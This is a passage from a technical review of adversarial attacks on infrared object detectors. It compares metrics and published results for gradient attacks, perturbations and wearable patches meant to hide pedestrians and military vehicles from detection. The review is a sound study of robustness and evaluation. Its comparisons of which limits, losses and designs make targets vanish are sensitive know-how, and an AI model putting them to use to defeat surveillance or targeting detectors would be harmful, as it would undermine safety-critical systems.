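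All these numbers also depend on the confidence threshold. Researchers who work on pedestrian detection often plot the miss rate against the number of false positives per image (FPPI), with one point for each threshold. *Deep convolutional neural networks for pedestrian detection* treats 0.1 FPPI, or one false alarm in ten images, as a reasonable working condition for a real system. To reduce the curve to one number, *Cascaded information enhancement and cross-modal attention feature fusion for multispectral pedestrian detection* (2023) uses the log-average miss rate:

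LAMR = exp[(ln m₁ + ln m₂ + … + ln m₉) / 9]

Here m₁ to m₉ are the miss rates at nine FPPI values between 0.01 and 1, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.

This curve can fail to show an attack. If a perturbation halves every score, halving the threshold restores the same hits and false alarms, so the curve does not change. But an operator who does not know about the attack has no reason to change the threshold. A test of a vanishing attack should therefore apply a threshold chosen on clean images to the adversarial ones.

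### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of targets detected in the clean images that the detector misses in the adversarial ones. Suppose a set of images contains 100 targets. The detector finds 90 of them in the clean images, and under attack it finds 30 of those 90 and no others. The miss rate under attack is 70 percent, while the success rate is (90 − 30) / 90, or 67 percent. The miss rate is higher because it includes the ten targets that the detector missed without any attack.

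If we lower the confidence threshold and rerun the detector on the same images, it finds 95 targets in the clean images and 60 in the adversarial ones.

| Threshold | Found, clean | Found, under attack | Miss rate under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 90 | 30 | 70% | 67% |
| Lower | 95 | 60 | 40% | 37% |

The perturbation is the same in both rows. Under attack, 30 targets had scores between the two thresholds, so the detector reports them once the threshold drops. A lower threshold will usually also produce more false alarms, which are not included in the success rate. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) gives an example from an ordinary photograph. Late in the attack, the detector found nothing at a threshold of 0.50 but still drew boxes at 0.25, though they were inaccurate.

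The subtraction in the example gives the right success rate only because the detector found no new targets under attack. Suppose that the detector had missed three of the 30 targets found under attack when it processed the clean images. Then only 27 of the original 90 would still be detected, and the success rate would be 70 percent. A program that computes the rate therefore has to track each target separately.

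Papers also divide by different totals. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) measures the success of attacks that hide objects as the share of all objects in the image that the detector misses. In the example, this gives 70 percent, but it would give 10 percent even without an attack.

A rate based on 90 targets is also imprecise. If the targets are independent, the 95 percent confidence interval around 67 percent runs from about 57 to 77. Counting video frames makes the sample look larger than it is, because neighbouring frames hardly differ. Van Lier and colleagues used only every fifteenth frame to train the detector for this reason, but they tested on all 1,800 frames of each one-minute recording. A rate per frame also doesn't show when the misses occur. A vehicle that the detector finds only in every third frame has the same miss rate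 as one that it follows for 20 seconds and then loses for 40.

### Why accuracy on chips is not detection performance

Osahor and Nasrabadi report 99 percent accuracy on chips. But a full frame has 2,925 windows (45 × 65), so a 1 percent error rate on background would still produce about 29 false alarms per frame. To reach 0.1 false alarms per frame, the network could make only one error in about 29,000 background windows.

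This calculation assumes a step of ten pixels, which Osahor and Nasrabadi do not specify. It also counts every wrong window as a separate alarm, although neighbouring wrong windows would merge into one bright patch on the heat map.

An accuracy of 99 percent is compatible with different error rates on background. The test quarter of the data held roughly 3,450 target chips and 1,250 clutter chips, so 99 percent accuracy means about 47 errors. If all 47 were clutter chips labelled as targets, the error rate on background would be 3.8 percent, or about 110 false alarms per frame. If all 47 were missed targets, the network would miss 1.4 percent of the targets and raise no false alarms.

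The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve separates these two kinds of error by plotting the share of target chips that the network recognises against the share of clutter chips that it mistakes for targets, with one point for each threshold. Osahor and Nasrabadi drew such curves for several perturbation strengths and for side, front and back views of the vehicles. The curves can make a system look better than it is. A false alarm share of 0.01 lies very close to the left edge of the plot, where a perfect network would be, even though it means 29 false alarms per frame. Detectors that output boxes have no fixed number of background cases to divide by, so researchers count false alarms per image instead.

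*Effective Pedestrian Detection Using Center-symmetric Local Binary/Trinary Patterns* (2010) gives two more reasons why results on single windows may not predict results on whole images. Tests on windows leave out detections at the wrong position or scale and false detections on parts of a body. If only the target examples are cropped, a classifier can also learn to recognise the effects of cropping at the window's edge, but this does not help it in a full frame.

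### Average precision

Average precision (AP) combines precision and recall over all thresholds. A program ranks all reported boxes by confidence and works down the list. After each box k, it calculates the precision Pₖ and the recall Rₖ so far, and then adds up

AP = Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) × Pₖ

This sum is the area under the curve of precision against recall. The mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over the object classes. Because the program scores each class separately, a tank the detector labels as a troop carrier counts as a miss for the tank class and a false alarm for the troop carrier class, even though the operator still sees a box.

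AP can miss the effect of an attack that lowers the detector's confidence, because AP depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose four images each contain one vehicle. The detector finds the four vehicles with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and raises one false alarm at 0.3. All the correct boxes rank above the false one, so AP is 1. An attack then reduces every confidence to 30 percent of its old value, so the vehicles score 0.27, 0.24, 0.21 and 0.18, and the false alarm 0.09. At a threshold of 0.25, the detector now reports only one of the four vehicles, but AP is still 1 because the order of the boxes has not changed. Yong, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out this weakness of AP in *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection*. ROC curves share it for the same reason.

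If the attack lowers the scores of the vehicles but leaves the false alarm at 0.3, the false alarm ranks first. The precision at the four vehicles is then 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5, and AP falls to 0.68. Many programs smooth the precision-recall curve before measuring its area, which gives 0.80. In both versions of the attack, an operator who uses a threshold of 0.25 loses three of the four vehicles.

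AP also depends on the lowest confidence score included in the curve. Some evaluations discard boxes with a confidence below 0.5 before calculating AP, and a paper may not mention this cutoff. In the example where every score falls to 30 percent, the cutoff would remove every box, so the same detector output would have an AP of 0 instead of 1.

AP also depends on how much overlap is required. Kim and colleagues use the version from the COCO photograph benchmark, which averages the results for ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Their unattacked EfficientDet detector scored 35.8 on Teledyne FLIR's road images by this measure, but 65.7 when an IoU of 0.5 was enough. The average also combines targets of different sizes, although AP was 19.4 for objects with an area below 32 × 32 pixels and 62.5 for those above 96 × 96.

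AP can fall even when the detector finds as many targets as before. When van Lier and colleagues tested a weak version of their pattern, mAP fell from 0.59 to 0.39, while recall rose from 0.70 to 0.72. This may be because mAP includes low-confidence boxes that the recall threshold excludes.

Some researchers therefore report confidence as well. *ARMOR* (2026), which tests a defence for detectors of cars in aerial images, reports both AP and the average confidence over all true objects. It treats confidence as the direct measure of attack success and uses AP to show the balance between hits and false alarms. However, the same average confidence can hide different numbers of missed targets. If an attack lowers the confidence for ten targets from 0.9 to 0.5, a detector with a threshold of 0.25 still finds all ten. If it leaves five at 0.9 and lowers the other five to 0.1, the average is also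 0.5, but the detector misses half of the targets.

Percentage reductions can be misleading when the clean score is already low. At 1,000 metres, van Lier and colleagues' pattern lowered mAP from 0.86 to 0.09, a reduction of 90 percent. At 4,500 metres it lowered mAP from 0.10 to 0.00, which they report as a reduction of 100 percent. The percentage is higher at 4,500 metres even though mAP fell by much less, because the detector hardly worked at that distance without the pattern. Their table includes the mAP values, and leaving out the 4,500-metre row would lower the average reduction by less than two percentage points, so their main result does not depend on it.

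### Noise of equal strength

Small, faint targets may disappear under any disturbance, so a drop in any of these scores does not prove that the perturbation's design caused it. The control is a meaningless pattern of the same strength.

In van Lier and colleagues' test, the detector's mAP was 0.55 on clean images and 0.07 with the trained pattern. With uniform random noise it stayed at 0.55, and with a shuffled copy of the trained pattern it fell to 0.46.

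The two controls, uniform noise and a shuffled copy of the trained pattern, have the same limit of 8/255 but probably differ in strength. Uniform noise takes every value between −8 and +8 grey levels equally often, so its typical size (the root mean square) is 8/√3, or 4.6 levels. The algorithm pushes a trained pattern towards the limit, so its typical size can be close to 8. The shuffled copy is as strong as the original, so it is the fairer control. Its result suggests that strength alone could account for 0.09 of the total fall of 0.48, and that the rest depends on where each value sits in the image.

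Besides Gaussian noise, Kim and colleagues tried salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. By the paper's measure of size, this noise was nearly ten times as large as their adversarial perturbations, but it lowered AP by only 0.3 points. Four gradient attacks, including FGSM and PGD, lowered AP by 4.0 points on average.

There are two ways to include the control in a success rate. Suppose a detector finds 100 targets in clean images, noise hides 40 of them, and the attack hides 90, including those 40. The first way is to subtract the noise's rate from the attack's, which gives 50 percent. The second is to exclude the 40 targets that noise hides, since they provide little evidence about the design of the attack. The attack hides 50 of the remaining 60, or 83 percent. Liang and colleagues use this conditional rate for their patches, with a plain grey patch of the same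 size as the control. They argue that subtraction understates an attack when the control causes many failures.

### How large is the change?

Most papers measure the size of a perturbation with a norm, which turns the list of pixel changes into one number. The two most common are the maximum norm, the largest change to any pixel, and the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

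The perturbation limit ε restricts the maximum norm, which does not depend on how many pixels change. Changing one pixel counts the same as changing the whole frame by the same amount. The Euclidean norm does depend on the number of changed pixels, but it allows a large change in one place. If every pixel of a 40 by 74 chip changes by 0.01, the Euclidean norm is √2,960 × 0.01, or about 0.54. A single pixel that changes by 0.54 gives the same norm and would appear as a bright dot.

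The Euclidean norm also grows with the size of the image. A change of 0.01 in every pixel of a 640 by 512 frame has a norm of 5.7, over ten times the value for the chip, although it looks no stronger. Dividing by √n removes this effect and gives the typical change per pixel. Units can also cause confusion. The limits that Kim and colleagues set for their ten attacks on the FLIR images range from 0.004 for FGSM to 30 for an attack based on rescaled random noise. The attacks do not all use the same norm, so their limits are not directly comparable.

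Rounding limits how small a useful change can be. An 8-bit file stores only whole grey levels, so rounding removes any change of less than half a level, or about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Osahor and Nasrabadi found that their classifier's accuracy stayed high for ε up to 0.001. That is about one level in the 10-bit images they used, but only a quarter of a level in an 8-bit file, where rounding would remove it.

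Neither norm considers what the image looks like underneath. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images by their average brightness, contrast and pattern:

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)]

Here x is a window of the clean image and y is the same window of the adversarial one. The μ terms are the average brightness of each window, σₓ² and σᵧ² are the variances, and σₓᵧ is the covariance, which is high when both windows get brighter and darker in the same places. The constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by very small numbers and usually equal 0.0001 and 0.0009 when pixel values range from 0 to 1. Identical windows score 1, and the image's score is the average over all its windows.

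The table gives SSIM for three changes that all have a maximum of 8/255. The grain raises or lowers each pixel by eight grey levels at random. The standard deviation of brightness is 0.01 in the smooth window, which represents clear sky, and 0.15 in the busy window.

| Change | Window | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Fine grain | Smooth | 0.53 |
| Fine grain | Busy | 0.98 |
| Uniform brightening from 0.50 to 0.53 | Either | 0.998 |

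The maximum norm is the same in every row, and so is the Euclidean norm for windows of equal size. SSIM differs because grain almost hides the faint variation in the smooth window but has little effect on the busy one. Infrared scenes often contain large smooth areas of sky, water or road, so SSIM values from richly textured photographs do not apply to them. SSIM averaged over the whole frame can also be high when one part of the image has changed badly. Only tests with observers can show whether people notice the change.

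### From grey levels to kelvin

In a thermal image, a change in brightness corresponds to a change in apparent temperature. If the conversion to grey levels is linear, the relation is simple:

temperature change = ε × temperature span of the image

A difference of one kelvin equals a difference of one degree Celsius. For an image that spans 20 K from black to white, one grey level is about 0.08 K. A perturbation limit of 8/255 corresponds to 0.63 K, and a limit of 0.1 corresponds to 2 K.

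For comparison, thermal camera makers state the noise equivalent temperature difference (NETD). FTMC's *Noise Equivalent Temperature Difference (NETD)* defines it as the temperature difference between an object and its surroundings that changes the signal by as much as the camera's typical noise over time. MoviTHERM, a thermal imaging company, gives typical values of about 0.045 K for uncooled microbolometer cameras and 0.018 K for cooled scientific ones.

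| Span of the image | 8/255 | 0.1 | 8/255 compared with noise of 0.045 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 K | 0.16 K | 0.5 K | 3.5 times |
| 20 K | 0.63 K | 2.0 K | 14 times |
| 60 K | 1.9 K | 6.0 K | 42 times |

For a cooled camera and a scene spanning 20 K, the perturbation is 35 times as large as the sensor noise, even if it looks faint on a screen. For an uncooled camera, the two would be equal only if the whole scene spanned about 1.4 K. If the system checked the noise level of its images, such a pattern could not pass as normal noise.

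The comparison is rough because NETD is a typical value, while ε is a maximum, and random noise sometimes reaches three times its typical value. NETD also excludes fixed-pattern noise and depends on the temperature of the object in the test. *Measurement and Analysis of the Parameters of Modern Long-Range Thermal Imaging Cameras* (2021) also lists the minimum resolvable temperature difference as a basic parameter. This is the smallest temperature difference at which an observer can make out a pattern of bars. It rises as the bars get finer, so a fine-grained pattern can be well above the NETD and still be hard for a person to see.

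Automatic gain control complicates the conversion because it spreads the grey levels unevenly across temperatures. If half of the 256 levels cover a common temperature range of only 2 K, eight levels in that range correspond to 0.125 K instead of 0.63 K. In daytime mid-wave images, brightness also includes reflected sunlight, so the conversion gives an apparent temperature, not the surface temperature. Readers cannot convert ε to a temperature if a paper omits the span or the mapping.

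### A proposed standard

In May 2026, Yong and colleagues at Xi'an Jiaotong University proposed a common set of measures for physical attacks on infrared detectors. Their own attack is a patch of heat-blocking material that a person wears. A sum of waves, called a Fourier series, describes its outline, and an algorithm adjusts the waves until the detector loses the person. They propose four measures:

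- the attack success rate as a curve over all confidence thresholds;
- AP from the full precision-recall curve, including boxes with low confidence;
- the average fall in confidence;
- the area of the patch as a share of the target's box.

Yong and colleagues use the curve because other papers report success at a single, often lenient threshold. A threshold of 0.7 is lenient because a target counts as hidden once the detector's confidence drops below that value. When they rebuilt an earlier patch attack and tested it on YOLOv3, it succeeded about 95 percent of the time at a threshold of 0.8, but only 10 percent at 0.6. They consider *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), whose abstract gives a single success rate of 91.49 percent, one of the papers whose high claims need to be checked with such a curve.

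Yong and colleagues' second complaint is about AP curves that leave out low-confidence boxes. *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations* (Wei, Yu and Huang, 2023) reports that its patches lowered AP from 100 to 12.05 percent, with a success rate of 93.60 percent. When Yong and colleagues compared this method with their own and two others using the full curve, their own patch lowered AP the most, from 100 to 91 percent. Their test used different images, so how AP was calculated may explain only part of the gap.

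Their results also show why one measure is not enough. On YOLOv3, their patch lowered the average confidence by 0.72 but AP by less than 0.1. On Faster R-CNN, AP fell from 1.0 to 0.21. When a person wore the real patch 25 to 35 metres away, the success rate was 88 percent at a threshold of 0.5, 60 percent at 0.3 and 11 percent at 0.1. The abstract gives only the figure for 0.5.

Yong and colleagues' results call for some caution because their method does best on measures they chose themselves. They also tested on about 120 pedestrians with the highest detector confidence, so that AP was 100 percent before the attack. This avoids taking percentages of a score near zero, but it leaves out the faint targets that matter most at long range. The case for a full curve does not depend on these choices, since the example with 90 and 95 targets shows the same effect with simple arithmetic.

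The area share doesn't help with small digital perturbations because the pattern can cover the whole frame. A norm together with SSIM can replace it. The proposal also lacks a control with a meaningless pattern, which perturbation studies need. In existing work on infrared perturbations, Osahor and Nasrabadi report accuracy and ROC curves on chips, Kim and colleagues report AP averaged over ten overlap limits, and van Lier and colleagues report mAP at a single limit. None reports a success rate over all thresholds, so readers cannot tell from the published figures which attack hides the most targets.

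## How badly do detectors fail when each image gets its own perturbation?

When each infrared image gets its own perturbation, published results range from almost no effect to near-total failure. Average precision (AP) fell by 0.2 points in one test and by 69.5 in another. Attacks of this kind should do the most damage because the attacker can fit each perturbation to its scene, but the researchers allowed changes of very different sizes, and their loss functions covered anything from a single box to every object in the frame.

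### Military vehicles on chips

Osahor and Nasrabadi (2019), in *Design of adversarial targets*, attacked classifiers that recognise a target and name its type. They perturbed infrared images using both targeted attacks and non-targeted attacks, which succeed if the classifier gives any wrong answer. They describe the results as promising in the abstract but give no figures there. An attack on such a classifier can succeed by making it label a tank as a truck, but the operator still learns that a vehicle is there.

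Osahor and Nasrabadi (2021) studied the more dangerous error, in which the network labels a vehicle as background. They attacked the VGG16 chip classifier described earlier, which was about 99 percent accurate on unaltered chips from the Comanche collection, and changed pixels only in the target region. They also compared heat maps of full frames before and after the attack. A successful perturbation removes the bright patch over the vehicle. They report that performance fell by over 40 percent.

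The paper doesn't make clear whether the 40 percent drop was in accuracy on all test chips or in the share of targets that the network recognised. The test set held roughly 3,450 target chips and 1,250 clutter chips, and an attack on targets leaves the clutter unchanged. If overall accuracy fell from 99 to 59 percent, the network would still classify about 1,240 clutter chips correctly but only about 1,535 targets, so it would miss 55 percent of the targets. If the drop was in the share of targets recognised, it would miss about 41 percent.

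Both figures are modest for a white-box attack on an undefended network with two classes, since the attacker only has to push the probability of "target" below one half. A small perturbation limit could explain this, but the size of the perturbation is uncertain. The paper names the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step, but describes repeated steps of gradient descent. If ε is the size of each step and nothing clips the total change, twenty steps of 0.001 could change a pixel by 0.02. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, that is about 20 grey levels in a 10-bit image, compared with about one for a single step. Osahor and Nasrabadi found perturbations with ε below 0.001 harmless, but these would change a pixel by at most one grey level only if the attack took a single step or clipped the total change.

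They did not test random noise of the same strength. This hardly matters for changes of one or two grey levels, because noise that faint is unlikely to disturb a classifier, but a test at 20 levels would be useful for showing how many vehicles noise alone can hide.

The paper also omits how far the window moves at each step, which affects how often a vehicle disappears from the heat map. If the step is as large as the window, a single window may cover most of the vehicle, and the attack only has to fool the network once. With a step of ten pixels, the window that best covers the vehicle has eight neighbours within one step of it, and the attack may have to fool the network on all nine. If it succeeded on each window with a probability of 55 percent, and the results were independent, it would succeed on all nine only about once in 200 cases. Neighbouring windows share most of their pixels,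 so the true rate lies between 0.5 and 55 percent. A few heat maps are not enough to establish how often a vehicle disappears.

### Ten attacks on road scenes

Kim and colleagues tested their attacks on scenes with many objects. They used 10,228 thermal images from Teledyne FLIR, with labels for people, bicycles and cars, and 6,319 far-infrared images from MSOD (multispectral object detection), whose labels also include traffic cones. Their main detector was EfficientDet, a one-stage network. They trained it first on ordinary photographs and then on infrared images, and the first step raised its AP on the FLIR images by 12.5 points.

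The table shows six of the ten attacks, all with the loss computed on the largest box in each image. Size is the paper's own measure of the distance between the clean and the adversarial image.

| Change to the image | Size, FLIR | AP, FLIR | Size, MSOD | AP, MSOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 35.8 | 0 | 40.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 3.03 | 35.7 | – | – |
| FGSM | 0.25 | 29.4 | 0.01 | 37.8 |
| Iterated FGSM | 0.21 | 32.3 | 0.01 | 39.6 |
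| PGD | 0.32 | 31.3 | 0.01 | 40.2 |
| DeepFool | 0.26 | 32.5 | 0.04 | 37.8 |
| VAT | 0.02 | 31.7 | 0.03 | 35.0 |
| Inversion | 42.8 | 29.9 | 92.5 | 28.6 |

Inversion makes bright pixels dark and dark pixels bright. It needs no gradient, and anyone looking at the image can see the change. VAT, named after a training method called virtual adversarial training, pushes the network's output for the altered image as far as possible from its output for the clean one.

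VAT harmed detection on the FLIR images nearly as much as projected gradient descent (PGD) did, with a perturbation about a sixteenth of the size. FGSM and PGD limit the largest change to any pixel and use only the sign of the gradient, so they also alter pixels that barely affect the detector, which tends to make the perturbation larger overall than it needs to be. VAT limits the perturbation's Euclidean length and can leave such pixels almost unchanged.

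FGSM unexpectedly did more damage than PGD on the MSOD images. Both had a limit of 0.0007, but FGSM lowered AP by 2.6 points and PGD by only 0.2. PGD takes several corrected steps within the same limit, so it should raise the loss at least as much as FGSM's single step. Perhaps PGD's steps were too few or too short, or it raised the loss for the chosen box without making the others worse. Either way, the result is weak evidence that an infrared detector can withstand PGD.

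The limits for MSOD are also so small that an ordinary image file could not store the perturbation. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, 0.0007 is less than a fifth of an 8-bit grey level, so saving the image would round the change away. Many detection programs rescale brightness to a wider range before the first layer, and if the limit applies to that range, the change is even smaller. An attacker could only use such a perturbation by changing pixel values inside the program after it loads the image. On the FLIR images, the limit was 0.004 for FGSM and 0.014 for PGD, or about 1.0 and 3.6 grey levels.

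Kim and colleagues also tested YOLOv4 on the images they had perturbed to attack EfficientDet. YOLOv4's AP fell much less than EfficientDet's, but this only tested whether the attack transfers. It did not measure how much YOLOv4's AP would fall under an attack computed from its own weights.

### Why AP fell so little

The loss covers one box per image, while the 1,366 FLIR test images contain 11,682 labelled objects, or about 8.6 per image. If the attack hid only the chosen object in each image, it would remove 1,366 objects, or 11.7 percent of the total. If these objects were as easy to detect as the rest, AP would fall by about the same share, from 35.8 to 31.6. PGD lowered it to 31.3, so at first sight the attack seems to have hidden the chosen objects and left the others detectable.

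The scores by object size do not support this explanation. In any image with objects larger than 96 × 96 pixels, the largest box belongs to one of them. If the attack had regularly removed the largest box, AP for these large objects would have fallen sharply. With PGD it fell only from 62.5 to 60.2, or by 4 percent. For small objects, which are rarely the largest in an image, it fell by 10 percent. The perturbation apparently did not hide most of the objects it was computed for, but slightly disturbed the detector's results across the frame.

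Some of the lost points also come from boxes that became less accurate. With PGD, AP fell by 9 percent when a match required an overlap of 0.5 (from 65.7 to 60.1) and by 26 percent when it required 0.75 (from 35.9 to 26.6). With FGSM, it fell by 14 and 26 percent. If the perturbations had only made targets disappear at random, AP would have fallen by a similar percentage at both overlaps, so many boxes probably stayed near their targets but fitted them less closely. An operator would hardly notice this, but it greatly lowers AP averaged over ten overlap limits.

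Kim and colleagues then raised the limits on perturbation size. With FGSM, its iterated form and PGD, AP now fell by nearly 20 points, from 35.8 to about 16. Removing one typical object per image would lower AP by only about four points, so the stronger perturbations must have disturbed many objects that the loss did not include. This is possible because the same filters process every part of the image and FGSM changes even pixels far from the chosen box by the full limit. The small limits in the main experiment therefore explain much of why AP fell so little there.

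The attacks also changed the detector's Grad-CAM maps, which are computed from gradients and show which areas of an image contributed most to a class. Kim and colleagues compared these maps for clean and adversarial images. In one example, the detector recognised a bicycle and a person in the clean image, but after an FGSM attack it mistook a person and a table for a bicycle.

### YOLO-v8, Faster R-CNN and a transformer

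In March 2026 Zhao and colleagues published attack results for newer detectors as a baseline for their own defence. They tested Faster R-CNN and the older one-stage detector SSD, as well as YOLO-v8, from 2023, and DINO, from 2022. DINO uses a transformer, a network whose attention layers let every part of an image influence the result for every other part.

Zhao and colleagues attacked each detector in several ways. One version of PGD raises the part of the training loss for an object's class, and another raises the part for its position. Both take ten steps and change each pixel by at most 8/255, or eight grey levels. A third attack, CWA, weights the classes differently in the loss. The table shows mean average precision (mAP) at an overlap of 0.5 for detectors they trained without any defence. M³FD contains 4,200 pairs of infrared and colour images of people, lights and four kinds of vehicle.

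| Detector | Images | Clean | PGD, class | PGD, position | CWA | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | M³FD | 71.3 | 9.8 | 9.2 | 8.4 | 40.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | M³FD | 78.3 | 15.6 | 17.2 | 9.9 | 53.4 |
| YOLO-v8 | M³FD | 81.6 | 12.1 | 12.7 | 7.6 | 51.7 |
| DINO | M³FD | 86.9 | 17.8 | 19.6 | 9.8 | 60.9 |
| SSD | FLIR | 61.9 | 8.8 | 8.5 | 5.6 | 38.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | FLIR | 64.2 | 12.4 | 11.3 | 9.4 | 39.9 |

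With PGD on the class, the four detectors lost between 80 and 86 percent of their clean mAP on M³FD, and DINO and Faster R-CNN lost less than YOLO-v8 and SSD. CWA was the strongest of the three attacks in every comparison, reducing all the detectors to between 9 and 15 percent of their clean scores. Better accuracy on clean images gave little protection. DINO scored 15.6 points above SSD on clean M³FD images but only 1.4 points above it under CWA.

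Dense adversary generation (DAG), another attack in the same tests, took 150 steps to PGD's ten. It left DINO at 13.3 and YOLO-v8 at 11.9, close to PGD's results. On the FLIR images it was weaker than PGD against Faster R-CNN, which still scored 15.6, so computing time evidently was not what limited the attacks.

Noise also did a lot of damage in Zhao and colleagues' test, lowering YOLO-v8's score by 29.9 points, compared with 69.5 for PGD on the class. In Kim and colleagues' test, noise lowered the score by 0.1 points, and in van Lier and colleagues' test, uniform noise with a limit of 8/255 left mAP unchanged. Zhao and colleagues include noise as an everyday disturbance, along with blur and scattered white pixels, and theirs was therefore probably much stronger than their adversarial perturbations. If so, subtracting the effect of the noise from that of the attack would understate how much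 the perturbation's design matters.

None of these attacks is optimized specifically to make the detector miss targets. Displaced boxes, wrong labels and false objects also lower mAP. The near-total loss of mAP shows that the detector's output is unreliable, but an operator might see a screen full of wrong boxes, which can alert them to a fault, whereas a vanishing attack would leave the screen empty.

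### Recall in transformer detectors

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu, 2024) gives more detailed results for transformers, but on ordinary photographs. It reports attacks on four versions of DETR, the detector from which DINO descends. DETR has no anchors and does not need non-maximum suppression to remove duplicate boxes. This could make a vanishing attack easier, because fewer neighbouring boxes can replace one that drops below the threshold.

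With ten steps of PGD, AP for the smallest version fell from 0.420 to 0.070 on photographs from the COCO benchmark and from 0.378 to 0.034 on KITTI, a collection of road scenes. Nazeri and colleagues also report that average recall, which does not depend on false alarms, fell from 0.574 to 0.165 on COCO and from 0.561 to 0.112 on KITTI, so false objects cannot account for the whole drop. But these figures still count a target with the wrong label as missed, and the attacks' loss functions reward wrong labels.

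These results also show that repeated steps make an attack more effective. FGSM with a limit of 0.1, or about 25 grey levels, reduced AP on COCO to 0.188. PGD, which takes repeated steps, reduced it to 0.070 with a limit of only 10 grey levels. The paper also lists ε values up to 0.1 for PGD, but these are the length of each step, and a separate bound of 10/255 limits the total change. Equal ε values therefore don't mean that the two attacks changed the image by the same amount.

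Nazeri and colleagues then designed an attack for DETR. It takes one small gradient step, then runs a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack. The loss includes the class, the box's position and its overlap with the true box, and it uses predictions from DETR's intermediate and final layers. On COCO, the attack lowered the AP of the largest version of DETR from 0.449 to 0.034, compared with 0.063 for PGD, and the changes were less visible. On KITTI, PGD did more damage. A loss that fits the detector's structure can therefore reduce the perturbation needed, though the gain depends on the images.

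Nazeri and colleagues conclude that attention gives a detector no additional protection, although they had considered that it might, because it can draw on the whole scene. In one example, the attention map of the last encoder layer covered the entire object in the clean image but a smaller area under the PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks. DINO's results on infrared images are consistent with their conclusion.

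### A success rate of 95.7 percent

Yu and Qi, who pass their perturbation through a frequency filter, report success rates instead of AP. At a perturbation limit of 0.1, the filtered attack succeeds 95.7 percent of the time, compared with 93.4 percent for PGD, 81.2 percent for FGSM and 17.3 percent for random noise. That limit is about three times Zhao and colleagues' and 25 times the one Kim and colleagues set for FGSM on the FLIR images.

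For patches, Liang and colleagues use a conditional rate that excludes cases where the control alone succeeds. The same rate can be computed here, using the noise result as the control. If each attack also succeeds in all of the excluded cases, the rate is 94.8 percent for the filtered attack, 92.0 percent for PGD and 77.3 percent for FGSM. Excluding those cases barely changes the results, even though the noise alone does considerable harm.

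The meaning of these rates depends on how successes are counted. If each target counts separately, 95.7 percent means that the detector misses almost every target. If an image counts as a success when the detector misses at least one target in it, the detector could still be finding about two targets out of three. In scenes with 8.6 targets each, like the FLIR test images, an attack that hides 31 percent of targets independently of each other would succeed in 95.7 percent of images, and noise that hides 2 percent of targets would succeed in 17 percent.

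The filtered attack beat PGD by 2.3 points, even though PGD can choose any perturbation within the limit, including the filtered ones. If both attacks use the same loss and search well, PGD should do at least as well against the detector for which they compute the perturbation. PGD may have had too few steps or a different loss, or the difference may be chance. With independent samples, distinguishing a difference of this size from sampling error would take about 750 cases per attack. The results are compatible with a filter that weakens the attack only slightly, but they do not establish that filtering makes a perturbation stronger.

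### Limit, loss, detector or metric?

The next table compares the tests that report a score before and after the attack. It converts perturbation limits to 8-bit grey levels, assuming brightness runs from 0 to 1.

| Test | Detector | Limit | Loss covers | Measure | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osahor and Nasrabadi | VGG16 on chips | Unclear | One chip | Unclear | About 99% | Over 40% lower |
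| Kim and colleagues, FGSM | EfficientDet | 1.0 | Largest box | AP, overlap 0.5 | 65.7 | 56.2 |
| Kim and colleagues, PGD | EfficientDet | 3.6 | Largest box | AP, overlap 0.5 | 65.7 | 60.1 |
| Zhao and colleagues, PGD on class | Faster R-CNN | 8 | All objects | mAP, overlap 0.5 | 64.2 | 12.4 |
| Nazeri and colleagues, PGD | DETR, photographs | 10 | All objects | AP, ten overlaps | 42.0 | 7.0 |

Kim and colleagues' PGD test and Zhao and colleagues' test on Faster R-CNN are the most useful to compare. Both used FLIR road scenes, and the detectors scored similarly on clean images, although Kim and colleagues used three classes and Zhao and colleagues' version of the data has fifteen. Under attack, one detector lost 9 percent of its score and the other lost 81 percent.

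The metric explains little of this gap, since both scores in the table require an overlap of 0.5. Averaging over ten overlap thresholds would only raise the loss Kim and colleagues measured from 9 to 13 percent. The type of detector does not seem to explain much either. The four detectors Zhao and colleagues tested differ more in design than EfficientDet and SSD do, yet all four lost at least 80 percent to the same attack on M³FD.

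The remaining gap could come from the limit or the loss. When Kim and colleagues raised the limits but still computed their loss on a single box, the drop in AP grew to about 56 percent of the clean value. The limit can therefore explain more than half of the gap. The rest may come from a loss that covers every object, more effective steps or details of the training. Separating these causes would require running both losses on one detector at the same limit.

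Osahor and Nasrabadi's result does not fit into this comparison because they attacked a chip classifier, which gives one label per target. Its accuracy does not measure errors such as a moved box or a false object elsewhere in the frame. Their attack is also easier in one respect, because it only has to change one label per chip. A 40 percent fall in their classifier's accuracy and an 80 percent fall in a detector's mAP therefore do not show that newer detectors are twice as vulnerable.

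Dai and Jiang also attacked Faster R-CNN on FLIR images. They customise the perturbation for each image by controlling the direction of the gradient updates and adjusting the loss. In their abstract, they call the deception significant but give no figure. They count wrong labels and new false targets as successes, so Zhao and colleagues' scores for the same detector are the closest available measure of the damage such an attack can do.

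### Small and distant targets

Aerial and satellite images pose a different problem because each target covers only a few pixels. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) say in *Object Detection Adversarial Attack for Infrared Imagery in Remote Sensing* that earlier attacks on detectors work poorly on small targets, add much perturbation that has no effect, and take a long time to compute.

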